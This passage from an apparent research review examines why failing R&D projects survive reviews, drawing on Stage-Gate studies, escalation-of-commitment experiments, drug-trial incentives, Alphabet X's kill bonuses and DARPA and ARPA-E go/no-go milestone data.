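They also note that the success rate of new products has hardly moved in 30 years, from 58% in 1990 to 59.6% in 2021. Between 1990 and 2012, the share of surveyed firms with a formal process rose from 54.5% to 68.2%. This is only weak evidence against large gains from formal processes, because the samples changed a great deal between surveys, firms may have attempted harder products, and each firm used its own definition of success.

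### Strict criteria and novel products

Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, asked whether strict gates could do harm. They surveyed 120 projects that had used Stage-Gate and examined how rigorously the gatekeepers applied their criteria, how inflexible the project became, whether the team failed to learn, and how the product performed in the market. They also took account of the product's novelty and the turbulence of the firm's technology and markets.

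Projects were less flexible when gatekeepers repeatedly applied objective criteria and enforced them strictly. Inflexibility led to more failures to learn, especially when the firm's technological environment was turbulent. These failures hurt the market performance of novel products. Conditional approval at the gates did not reduce the harm.

A plausible explanation is that a team that wins its budget by promising a particular design has a strong reason to deliver it, even after customers' reactions suggest a different one. Separate evidence supports the importance of learning. The meta-analysis *Information processing and new product success* found that the way organisations process information has an overall positive effect on new products. It did not examine gates, and there seems to be no meta-analysis of Stage-Gate itself.

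Sethi and Iqbal's study is a survey, so its causal chain is an interpretation of correlations. Because it measures market performance, it can only cover products that reached the market, and it leaves out whatever companies saved by killing bad projects. Strict gates could therefore be worth having even if they make the surviving novel products worse.

Cooper generally responds to complaints about rigidity by saying that companies misuse the method. In 2008 he called it a misconception that Stage-Gate is a rigid system. Cooper and Zhao likewise blame poor implementation, in which teams treat getting through the gate as winning and spend their time on slides instead of customers.

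That surely describes some companies, but it doesn't explain away Sethi and Iqbal's result. Cooper and Edgett's own list of best practices includes objective criteria and disciplined gatekeepers. Conditional approval, the remedy Cooper proposed in the 1990s and again in 2026, did not help in the survey. If ordinary companies tend to misuse the method, a company thinking of adopting it should expect to do the same.

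Cooper's better reply is to treat novel projects differently. In his article for Pragmatic Marketing, he says the traditional process suits known kinds of product, and he recommends more flexible criteria for bolder ones. Corning used such an approach for Gorilla Glass. The team began each stage by listing the main risks and untested assumptions, then used that list to decide what to bring to the next gate. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 automotive engineering managers, offers some support for this approach, as firms that modified their process gained efficiency without giving up much novelty.

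How much a team benefits from flexibility may depend on its members' expertise. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (Robey, Hellman and colleagues, 2019) compared two teams that had developed successful products with two that had not. Flexibility helped the teams with both technical and commercial expertise, one of which radically redefined its product midway. The teams with narrower expertise used their freedom to skip market research or to concentrate on technical problems, and they built products that too few people wanted. The comparison suggests that expertise matters, but four teams are too few to test the idea.

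Most of the evidence covers physical products that companies develop for sale. Of the firms in the PDMA survey that used stage-gate, 54% made mostly hardware and only 10% mostly software. The median business in Cooper and Edgett's sample had sales of $1 billion and spent 4% of that on research and development. These companies could count sales and profits within a few years of launch, which isn't possible for many research projects. Cooper has a version for technology development, "Stage-Gate-TD", and some firms use more qualitative criteria for such work, but Cooper and Edgett give no separate results for it.

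## Why do failing projects survive reviews, and does rewarding people for stopping help?

Cooper and Edgett found that many gate meetings end without a decision. At some, everyone may sincerely believe in the project, while at others people have lost faith but have reasons to keep quiet. The second case produces a *zombie project*, which keeps its staff and budget although few people involved expect it to succeed. A bonus for stopping may persuade people to voice doubts they already have, but it can't do much if the team has no doubts.

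### Responsibility or belief?

*Escalation of commitment* means continuing to invest in a failing course of action despite clear evidence that stopping would be better. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive who divides research money at a company. Some students chose which of two divisions would get an initial $10 million, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. They then learned whether the division had done well or badly, and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. When the division had done badly, students gave it an average of about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves and about $9 million if somebody else had.

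The students could not have known that giving more was a mistake, since a struggling division might have needed the money most. Later studies have also not clearly replicated Staw's result. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising investments, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) got mixed results.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives a case with a clearer answer. All 20 academic experts who were shown the failing product's financial figures chose to stop. Between 45% and 100% of the executives chose to continue, depending on the version of the experiment.

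*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) used a similar case to separate the effects of responsibility and belief. Its 142 participants, mostly MBA students, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery and launch an improved valve for trucks. Ninety-eight of them made the launch decision themselves. The researchers told them that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and then put them in charge of the product. The other 44 gave anonymous opinions to a boss who would decide, and later heard that they had worked on a different project for the next two years.

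The participants then learned that the valve's market share was well below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct, although the market had grown faster than expected. An analyst's revised forecast showed that the company would do better to withdraw the valve and sell the equipment. Of the 130 participants included in the final analysis, 68 kept the product.

People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Biyalogorsky and colleagues adjusted for what each person now believed about the valve. They conclude that responsibility is not the main cause of escalation, but their figures don't quite support this. They estimate that responsibility multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before the adjustment and by 2.2 after it. The adjustment made the estimate less precise but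 hardly reduced it, so responsibility may still matter a good deal.

The evidence that belief matters is stronger. Participants who had thought more highly of the valve at the start took a more favourable view of the later market figures than their earlier information justified. The analyst had told them that market share accounted for 70% of the project's financial prospects, but when the news about a factor was bad, participants tended to decide that it mattered less, though nothing they had read suggested this. Somebody who does this at a gate isn't hiding anything, and may be surprised to hear that the project looks hopeless to an outsider.

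### Which remedies worked?

Boulding and colleagues tested five decision aids in their 1997 experiments. Better information did not help much. Neither did asking executives to commit at launch to their own stopping rule, which some later ignored. A rule that someone else had set beforehand worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker at the review worked slightly better still, but none of the five aids completely removed the bias toward continuing failing projects.

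This qualifies the case for writing kill criteria early. Foghorn's team chose its own threshold and stuck to it, but the executives in the experiments often didn't. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two other experiments, by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which people persisted most with goals they had set themselves and least with goals they had inherited. A funder who wants a team to stick to a criterion should therefore have someone outside the team set it, or at least approve it and keep a copy.

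If the problem is that decision-makers believe in the project, bringing in someone who had no part in starting it isn't enough. A director who has spent two years reading enthusiastic progress reports will have much the same opinion as the team. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend someone with no prior beliefs about the project. Such a person may know too little to judge difficult technical evidence, which is a real drawback in research. In a study of commercial lending that they cite, changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, question whether the change is necessary for projects that a company treats as real options.

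### One drug, one job

A manager may understand the bad news and still want to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, looked for this behavior in companies whose survival depended on one or two drugs.

Their model starts with a manager who has seen the results of phase I, the small trials that mainly test safety. Let p be the probability that phase II will succeed, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the compound if it stopped now. Shareholders want the trial to go ahead if

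pX − I ≥ A.

The manager also gets a private benefit, b, from keeping the project alive. It might be a job, or expertise that would be useless elsewhere. The manager therefore goes ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

If X is $200 million, I is $24 million and A is $6 million, shareholders should want at least a 15% chance of success. If b is worth $10 million to the manager, the manager will proceed at 10%. Drugs with a chance between 10% and 15% therefore go into phase II at the shareholders' expense. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could equally stand for over-optimism, so the model doesn't distinguish a manager protecting a job from one who sincerely overrates the drug.

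They tested the idea on 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. "Early-stage" firms are those that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The last row of the table is calculated from the others and is only approximate.

| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moving from phase I to phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
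| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moving from phase II to phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| Drugs reaching phase III, per 100 in phase I | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The most telling difference was between early-stage firms with and without cash reserves. Those without the money for phase II had to persuade outside investors to pay for it, and they were only slightly more likely than mature firms to go ahead. The early-stage firms that could pay for the trial themselves had the worst results, with one of their 31 phase II drugs going on to phase III.

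Excessive persistence can't explain everything, however. If the small firms had started with equally good drugs and let more of them through, at least as many should have reached phase III, but only half as many did. Their drugs were probably weaker to begin with, or the firms couldn't afford phase III, which cost large companies an average of $86 million, against about $24 million for phase II. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, points out that firms also choose compounds for commercial reasons, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean good scientific judgment.

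Large companies have created a similar problem through their pay schemes. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) reports that the share of drug companies in its sample that tied managers' pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. A common goal is the number of projects that move to the next trial phase. After a company introduced such goals, its managers sent more of its own drugs into trials, including less promising ones. The effect did not appear for drugs licensed from others, perhaps because licensing brings closer scrutiny and usually requires a further payment when the drug advances.

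The harm appeared in phase II. Da Rin and colleagues argue that this is where research teams have the greatest information advantage over their superiors, and where failure is so common that nobody gets blamed for it. They quote an industry analysis according to which team members "may be praised for their perseverance" when their weak project finally ends. Companies did not adopt these schemes at random, so something else about the adopters could explain part of the result. The contrast with licensed drugs makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

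### Why not just pay for the truth?

Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, argue that paying managers to admit when they know a project is weak has a drawback. Companies reward success so that managers will work hard, but that reward also tempts managers to push a bad product forward in case it succeeds. Paying them to kill bad products corrects this but also weakens the incentive to produce good ones.

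Rewarding managers for stopping bad products can weaken their incentive to work hard at finding good ones. Suppose hard work raises a manager's chance of finding a good product from 20% to 40%, and success brings a bonus of $100,000. Hard work is then worth an extra $20,000 on average. If the company also pays $40,000 for stopping a bad product, success pays only $60,000 more than stopping, so hard work is worth an extra $12,000. A manager who would need at least $15,000 to justify the extra effort would work hard under the old scheme but not the new one. The company would have to raise the success bonus to at least $115,000 to make the hard work worthwhile again.

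This assumes that the manager loses nothing by stopping. If stopping would cost the manager $40,000 in lost prospects, the payment only makes up for that loss, and hard work is still worth $20,000. The company would like to pay each manager exactly what they would lose, but it doesn't know how much that is. If it offers everyone enough to persuade the most reluctant manager, it overpays the others.

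### When everybody believes

People can also keep their doubts to themselves because everyone else seems confident. Royer (2003), in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, studied failed innovations at two French companies, the lens maker Essilor and the building-materials company Lafarge. In her account, enthusiasm spread from an early champion to colleagues and then to senior managers. They reassured one another and stayed confident despite evidence of trouble. Royer recommends appointing an "exit champion", a respected person whose job is to look for evidence that the project should end and to argue for ending it.

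Her account is plausible, but it rests on two projects she chose because they failed. Successful projects also need people who carry on through setbacks, and a study of failures can't show how often shared confidence is justified. Novel projects may be especially prone to this problem. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, suspected that managers would be more reluctant to end a very innovative project than an incremental one, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that their experiments supported this.

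Appointing an exit champion without changing who decides is a weaker remedy than the one in the experiments, where a new decision-maker could end the project. The champion has to persuade other people, who may still ignore the evidence.

### How a gate becomes a formality

All these pressures can operate even in a company that follows its gate process exactly. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its projects. Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly prove a business case wrong. Later the case was easier to check, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the product and were less willing to update the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the extra attention from the organisation apparently made the project less likely to end. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern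 in data from a second company.

Sony Ericsson had no good moment to stop a project, because the early reviews had too little evidence and people took little interest in the late ones. A project with bad figures could get help instead of being closed, which is reasonable if the problem is temporary but otherwise wastes money. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite similar evidence from information technology, where the best explanation for escalation was that people had replaced the goal of earning a return with the goal of finishing.

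Gates also lose their force in more specific ways:

- **The reviewers don't control the money.** Their decision is then only advice, as it was for the "death row" projects that Adner and Levinthal describe.
- **Somebody changes the criterion after seeing the result.** The executives who ignored their own stopping rules in the 1997 experiments are a clear case. Within a company, this is hard to distinguish from learning unless someone has kept the original wording and asks for a reason for each change.
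- **The team picks milestones it knows it can reach.** Companies rarely document this, but the pay schemes that Da Rin and colleagues studied show the motive. If a bonus depends on how many drugs enter the next phase, starting a trial is itself the achievement, whether or not the drug is any good.
- **The team reports a partial success as a success.** Clinical trials provide the best examples, because the original plan often survives. In 2001, a paper on a trial known as Study 329 described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective in adolescents. Le Noury and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the plan and the data and found that the drug had not beaten a placebo on any outcome specified in advance.

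A funder can guard against most of these by keeping a dated copy of the criteria and giving the reviewers the budget. Easy milestones are harder to prevent, since only people who understand the work can tell which results are in doubt. It helps to ask the team at the start how likely it thinks it is to miss each milestone. If the team sees almost no chance of missing one, reviewers will learn almost nothing when it is reached.

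### Paying people to stop

Alphabet's X is the best-known organisation that rewards people for ending their own projects. Its teams set kill criteria early and start with the hardest part. In a 2016 TED talk, Teller said that teams who end a project get applause from their colleagues and hugs from their managers, and that people get promoted for it. He said X had also paid a bonus to every member of teams that ended their projects, some of which had more than 30 people.

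Foghorn is a good example of what Teller described. Two larger projects at X are not.

| Project | Aim | Ended | Approximate age | Where it was when it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foghorn | Fuel from seawater | January 2016 | 2 years | Inside X |
| Makani | Electricity from flying wind turbines | February 2020 | 13 years | Separate Alphabet company |
| Loon | Internet access from balloons | January 2021 | 9 years | Separate Alphabet company |

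Makani started as an independent company in 2006, and Google bought it in 2013. Both Makani and Loon left X to become separate businesses before they closed. Their closing announcements gave much the same explanation, that developing a commercial product was longer and riskier work than people had hoped.

Loon also shows the limits of an early technical milestone. One of its balloons eventually flew for 312 days, far longer than the milestone required, but the company failed to get its costs low enough for a lasting business. It was sensible to test first whether the balloons could work, but passing that test was little evidence that the service could pay for itself.

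X may have been right to continue Makani and Loon for as long as it did, since a very large possible payoff can justify a long wait. But the two projects make it hard to argue that X's culture reliably ends projects early. Even Foghorn is weak evidence that the bonus works, because Hannun attributes the decision to the cost threshold and might well have ended the project without any reward.

X has also changed who makes the later decisions. By 2025 it was setting up projects as independent companies with outside investors. Taara, which sends internet traffic through beams of light using technology that grew out of Loon, left X in March 2025, with Alphabet as a minority shareholder. After such a move, the investors decide whether the work continues, and X's applause and bonuses no longer affect the decision. Investors have their own reasons for funding companies too long.

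Drug companies have tried similar rewards. BusinessWeek reported in 2007 that Peter Kim, then head of research at Merck, was promising stock options to scientists who gave up on losing projects. Eli Lilly has held "failure parties" since the 1990s to honour good experiments that did not work (Edmondson, 2011, *Strategies for Learning from Failure*). AstraZeneca later encouraged a culture of "truth seeking" in its project teams. Outside the drug industry, a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak told a class of senior managers about a stopped project he called "the world's fastest failure", and said he counted a team as successful when it rightly stopped investing in an idea.

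These accounts come mostly from the organisations themselves or from executives describing their own policies. None of the companies has published a comparison between teams that could earn a reward for stopping and similar teams that could not. The accounts also don't include estimates of how many stopped projects would have succeeded. A rise in the number of stopped projects could therefore mean that the reward is working or that teams are giving up on good ideas.

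The earlier worked example shows the danger. A project that passed its test had a 43% chance of success and was worth $18 million more to the funder if it continued. Suppose the team gets a bonus for stopping, expects little personal gain from success, and faces two more years of difficult work. The team would do best for itself by stopping, and could truthfully report that the project would probably have failed. *Get fat fast* describes projects whose workload people usually underestimate at the start, and asks whether Stage-Gate leads companies to drop some that could have succeeded. A reward for stopping would add to the pressure to drop them just when the true workload became clear.

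False kills may also make managers more reluctant to stop the next project, if they learn of the mistake. In the first of two experiments by Nickel and colleagues, 126 managers with experience of new products decided whether to continue funding an airbag sensor that was set to miss its targets for profit, sales and market share. Some had first read that they once advised against launching another sensor and that a competitor then succeeded with a similar one (a false kill). Others had read that they supported a launch that failed (a false pass). Managers in the false-kill group were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by an average of 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was fairly small, and the experiment had no comparison group without a past mistake, so it can't show whether the false kill encouraged persistence or the false pass discouraged it.

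A funder can reduce what a team loses when its project stops without rewarding a particular result. The managers of mature drug companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study lost less when a project ended because they had others to work on. A funder can give a team similar security by guaranteeing its next post before the review, whatever the outcome. It can also reward the team for running a decisive test early and reporting the result fully, with the same payment for a pass as for a failure, so that the payment gives the team no reason to prefer either. Somebody still has to judge whether the test was decisive, and that person should not be one of the project's supporters.

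## How do DARPA and ARPA-E use the Heilmeier questions and go/no-go milestones?

At DARPA, the program manager who designs a research program and chooses its teams also decides later which teams should continue. The experiments on escalation suggest that someone in this position will tend to be too optimistic. DARPA partly guards against this by asking hard questions before a program begins, setting measurable targets, and hiring program managers for only a few years.

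The US Department of Energy copied this model in 2009, when it opened ARPA-E to fund risky energy research. ARPA-E has let outsiders study its internal records, so most of the figures on how often managers stop projects come from those records.

### The eight questions

DARPA uses George Heilmeier's questions to assess every program its staff propose. The left column gives the agency's wording, and the right column gives the kind of proposal each question should screen out.

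| Question | What it screens out |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon. | Proposals with no goal that an outsider could understand |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice? | Work that others have already done, or that removes a limit nobody minds |
| What is new in your approach and why do you think it will be successful? | Repeats of failed approaches, and new ideas with no reason to expect them to work |
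| Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make? | Sound research whose success would change little |
| What are the risks? | Plans whose authors haven't looked for the likeliest cause of failure |
| How much will it cost? | Projects that would cost more than success is worth |
| How long will it take? | Projects that would finish too late to be useful |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success? | Projects whose progress nobody could check |

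The first seven questions help a manager decide whether to start. Only the eighth covers testing after work has begun, so only the eighth leads directly to a go/no-go milestone. But it doesn't cover what result counts as a pass, who will judge it, or what happens if the team fails.

Suppose a team wants to build a better car battery. It could answer the eighth question by promising to measure the battery's energy density after 18 months and again after three years. That is a reasonable answer, but the team could carry on after any result. A usable milestone would be that the program manager will end the funding unless an independent laboratory measures at least 150 watt-hours per kilogram in a complete battery pack by month 18. (The number is invented.)

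A funder can also ask the earlier questions again at each review, although Heilmeier's list doesn't include this step. For example, Foghorn's answer to "Who cares?" got worse when gasoline became cheaper, even though nothing had changed in the laboratory.

ARPA-H, the US health research agency set up on DARPA's model in 2022, added questions to Heilmeier's list about whether patients could afford and obtain the result, and about how people might misuse or misunderstand a program. These questions make applicants think about more consequences of success, but they don't help a manager decide when to stop a program.

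### From one manager's idea to a smaller field

DARPA hires its program managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for a single term of three to five years. As Azoulay and colleagues describe it, a new manager talks to researchers and military staff to find a problem that new technology might solve. The manager's office director and the head of DARPA must approve the program. The manager then chooses the teams, which DARPA calls *performers*, and doesn't have to consult outside reviewers. Managers often fund competing technologies. Performers report their progress every quarter.

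DARPA usually divides a program into phases and sets targets for each. In a battery program, the first phase might require a single working cell, the second a complete pack, and the third a pack that a factory could make cheaply. At the end of each phase, the program manager compares the results with the targets and decides which research teams to keep.

DARPA reduced the number of companies at each new phase of its High Productivity Computing Systems program, which developed new supercomputers. Cray, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, SGI and Sun took part in the first phase in 2002. DARPA chose Cray, IBM and Sun for the second phase in 2003, and only Cray and IBM for the third in 2006.

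When teams compete for funding, a manager with money for two of three teams has to drop one even if its work is good, whereas a fixed milestone lets through every team that reaches it. Choosing between competitors avoids one of the problems that Adner and Levinthal raised, since nobody has to prove that the dropped team's approach would fail. A false kill also does less harm when a rival is still pursuing the same goal. However, the agency has to pay for several teams at the start, and competition does not help if all of their approaches are wrong.

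ARPA-E's version is smaller. Its managers, called program directors, have three-year terms and may spend half of that time designing a program. A typical program might divide $30 million among ten teams. One of the first, BEEST, is an example in Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. It funded ten teams to develop batteries for electric cars, with these targets:

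- more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram
- more than 300 watt-hours per litre
- a cost of no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200

These targets applied to the program as a whole. After ARPA-E selects a project, the team and the program director negotiate the project's own milestones, budget and timetable. The team therefore helps write the criteria that could end its funding, but the agency must agree to them.

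The power to stop projects also lets ARPA-E take more risk in choosing which ones to start. The agency asks outside experts to score proposals, but its program directors don't have to follow the scores. Of the 165 completed projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores. Directors tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on patents, publications and early commercial activity.

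Directors presumably picked the low-scoring proposals in which they saw something the scores had missed, so this result doesn't show how an average low-scoring proposal would have done, or that the reviewers' scores were poor predictors. The result is still consistent with funding more uncertain projects and relying on later reviews to remove the bad ones, though that approach saves money only if directors are willing to stop them.

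### How strict was DARPA?

DARPA's emphasis on go/no-go reviews has changed over time. In the 1960s its managers had a lot of freedom and tended to fund the right people rather than a detailed plan. They could accept unsolicited proposals and carry unspent money over to the next year. During the Vietnam War the agency moved towards work with a direct military use. Heilmeier, who took over in 1975, emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews. In the 1990s DARPA returned to broad calls for ideas and gave researchers more discretion.

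Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2008, made the agency stricter again by making more use of dated go/no-go milestones and terminating projects that missed them. Under him, the share of DARPA's funding that went to academic researchers fell by half, while its total funding stayed the same. Critics, including the computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, objected to this decline and argued that short deadlines suited development work better than university research.

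The decline doesn't prove that milestones drove academics away. Tether also wanted DARPA to close the gap between scientific discoveries and military use, which would probably have moved money from universities to companies even without stricter reviews. The smaller academic share also doesn't show whether the agency got better or worse results. Finding out would require comparing similar projects under strict and loose reviews, and outsiders rarely see the necessary records. Azoulay and colleagues know of only two academic researchers who have had access to DARPA's internal archives.

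One reply to the worry that active management discourages exploration is that, in the ARPA model, the program manager does much of the exploring by choosing a neglected problem and backing several uncertain approaches to it. The manager can accept that many of these will fail, even though each research team has less freedom than it would under a long, flexible grant. The model therefore depends heavily on the manager's judgment. If the manager has misunderstood the problem, strict milestones will keep every team working on the wrong thing.

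### Red, yellow and green

*An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review of the agency's first six years by the US National Academies, gives the most detailed figures. Every quarter, program directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed significant go/no-go milestones and might not recover.

Directors gave a green rating in 55% of project quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. Only 9% of projects were green throughout, and 61% were never red. The agency terminated 25 projects early, and all but three of them had a final rating of red.

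The termination rate was either about 6% or about 11%, depending on which of the National Academies' counts of completed projects is correct. They give 440 in one place, but elsewhere count 234 out of the 471 projects that had started by the end of 2015.

On either count, missing a go/no-go milestone usually did not end a project. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so ARPA-E terminated between an eighth and a quarter of the projects with a red quarter. EERE's rules also let the agency decide what to do after a missed milestone, and ARPA-E's figures roughly indicate how much that discretion can matter.

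The next table gives the chance that a project with a given rating would have each rating in the following quarter.

| Rating now | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The table has no column for projects that ended, and each of its rows adds up to 100%. A project that ARPA-E terminated after a red quarter had no next rating, so the table almost certainly leaves it out. This makes a red rating look easier to recover from than it was.

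The effect is probably modest. If the 234 completed projects lasted an average of 2.7 years, as those in Goldstein and Kearney's sample did, they ran for about 2,500 quarters in total, of which roughly 180 were red. If 22 of those red quarters came just before a termination, then about 12% of red quarters led to termination, 58% to another red quarter and 30% to a better rating, compared with 34% in the table. This estimate is rough because it ignores projects that were rated red when they reached their planned end.

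Combining the table with the overall share of each colour gives about 15 declines and 10 improvements in ratings for every 100 quarters. The National Academies say that ratings were more likely to improve than to worsen, which is true of yellow projects, as they turned green more often than red. Declines were more common overall because most quarters were green, and a green project could only stay the same or get worse.

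### When a red project recovers

Some projects had several red quarters in a row, recovered, and ran to their planned end. The National Academies defend the directors' discretion by pointing out that a rule ending every project after two consecutive red quarters would have ended these too. For example, a lead researcher might have been ill for a few months, which would delay the work without making the idea any worse.

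The defence is reasonable, but it depends on what "recovered" means. When a team misses a milestone, the program director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any change was probably higher, because the agency's database had no separate label for modified milestones. A project could therefore turn from red to green because the technology improved or because the target became easier, and the ratings alone don't show which happened.

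Changing a milestone is often sensible. The team may have learned that the original target was unnecessary, and directors made targets harder when a team reached them too easily. The National Academies note that properly analyzing how these changes affected the ratings would require a systematic record of the reasons for them and a comparison group.

The ratings are not independent of the decision to stop either, because the program director who recommends termination also chooses the colour. A director who has already lost faith in a project may rate it red to justify ending it, which could help explain why nearly all the terminated projects finished on red.

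ARPA-E's records also allow a small test of whether a new decision-maker stops more projects. In the experiments by Boulding and colleagues, bringing in a new decision-maker was the most effective remedy for escalation. ARPA-E directors stay for only three years, so 70% of projects changed directors at least once. These projects were no more likely to end early than the others, after adjusting for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because so few projects ended early that the test could have missed even a fairly large effect.

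### More time, a little more money

Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or timetable than to cut it. In Goldstein and Kearney's sample, the average project grew from 2.22 to 2.72 years (23%) and from $2.14 million to $2.38 million (11%). The larger increase in time suggests that many projects were running late, not just growing because they had done well.

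ARPA-E managers can quickly terminate a project that fails to progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, but in the agency's early years they terminated at most about one project in ten. The Department of Energy (2025) gives a different impression, describing "strict technical and commercialization milestones" that allow ARPA-E to move money quickly to only the most promising technologies. Managers may have become stricter since 2015, when the detailed figures end.

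A low termination rate isn't necessarily a sign of weak management. Most ARPA-E projects last only two or three years, so by the time a serious problem becomes clear, there may be little money left to save.

Two agencies can have similar termination rates even if only one of them often stops projects because the research is failing. The Advanced Technology Program, an older US government scheme that shared the cost of risky industrial research with companies, made 768 awards, of which 77 ended early. That 10% rate is close to the higher estimate for ARPA-E. But only 14% of those 77, or about 11 projects, ended for lack of technical progress, whereas the National Academies think missed milestones were the most common reason at ARPA-E.

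### Did stopping projects improve the results?

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that ARPA-E changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. They also found that projects whose budgets or timetables the agency cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size.

This is what one would expect if program directors were good at spotting weak projects. But cutting a project can also reduce its output. A team that plans for three years and gets only two may have spent those two building equipment for experiments that it never runs. Comparing projects of the same final size doesn't remove this problem, because a team that planned for two years from the start would have organised the work differently.

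Even if the directors chose correctly, short-term outputs are a poor guide to whether a technology eventually succeeds. None of these studies shows whether terminating projects improved final outcomes. They don't estimate what the terminated projects might have achieved with more money, or how much the money saved helped the agency's other projects.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Goldstein and Kearney did much of the analysis for the 2017 review as consultants, and Azoulay and Fuchs sat on its committee. By 2024, Kearney was also an investor at a firm that supports some companies with ARPA-E funding. The figures could still be correct, but agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had collected the data.

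The National Academies published a favourable review of ARPA-E in August 2026. Companies that won an award later had more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). Mother Jones' *Here's one federal clean power program Trump hasn't destroyed yet* (2026) adds that the agency's $4 billion led to more than $20 billion in further funding, and that about 40% of its grants encouraged other companies to try similar technologies.

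These results concern the effect of getting an award, so they can't show how much go/no-go milestones contributed. ARPA-E may have chosen better companies in the first place, and its money, advice or reputation with investors may have helped them, whether or not it ever stopped a project. The new review recommends that ARPA-E do more to measure and communicate what it learns from projects that miss their milestones. It also recommends performance measures that reward risk-taking, which might make program directors less reluctant to stop a failing project.

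A better test would use changes of director. When a director leaves, some struggling projects may pass to a strict successor and others to a lenient one. If the agency assigned these projects more or less at random, researchers could compare what became of them years later. But the early data include only 25 terminations, which would be too few to learn much from.

The problem is worse when breakthroughs are rare. If one project in a thousand produced a breakthrough, a random group of 25 projects would contain 0.025 breakthroughs on average. ARPA-E could follow all its terminated projects for decades, find no missed breakthrough, and still not know whether its policy was too strict.

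### Goals that somebody can measure

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits only some kinds of research. They say it needs a clear mission that can be broken into quantifiable goals and subgoals, with measures of progress towards them. They also think it works best for young technologies with plenty of room to improve, in fields where private investors don't reliably take good ideas to market.

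Their example of a good target comes from GRIDS, an ARPA-E program for storing electricity on the power grid. Applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the industry. The program director could work backwards from that number to the cost of materials or the number of times a battery must recharge, and each could become a milestone.

As a contrast, they name the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain. Nobody can measure how much scientists understand about the brain, so a manager can't say what being a quarter of the way to the goal would mean. A team could still set milestones, such as recording from a certain number of neurons, but reaching them would show that the recording method had improved and might be little evidence that scientists understood the brain any better.

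Measurable goals are not enough on their own, however. Azoulay and colleagues describe technologies as following an S-shaped curve, on which early effort brings little improvement, later effort brings much more, and progress finally slows. ARPA-E looks for technologies near the beginning of the curve, where slow progress is least informative because a technology that will eventually succeed and one that never will may both improve very little in their first two years. An early milestone should therefore test whether the main obstacle can be overcome. For a new battery material, the test could be whether a small cell survives repeated charging, even if it stores less energy than batteries already on sale.

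## What do technology readiness levels and acquisition milestones control?

A battery cell that survives repeated charging in a laboratory still needs much more development before it can power a satellite. NASA's *technology readiness levels*, or TRLs, describe how far a technology's development has progressed. NASA and the US Defense Department use them to help decide when an expensive program may start building. TRLs have much less influence on whether a program ends, which in US defense depends more on milestone reviews and on a law meant to end programs whose costs grow too much.

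### The nine levels

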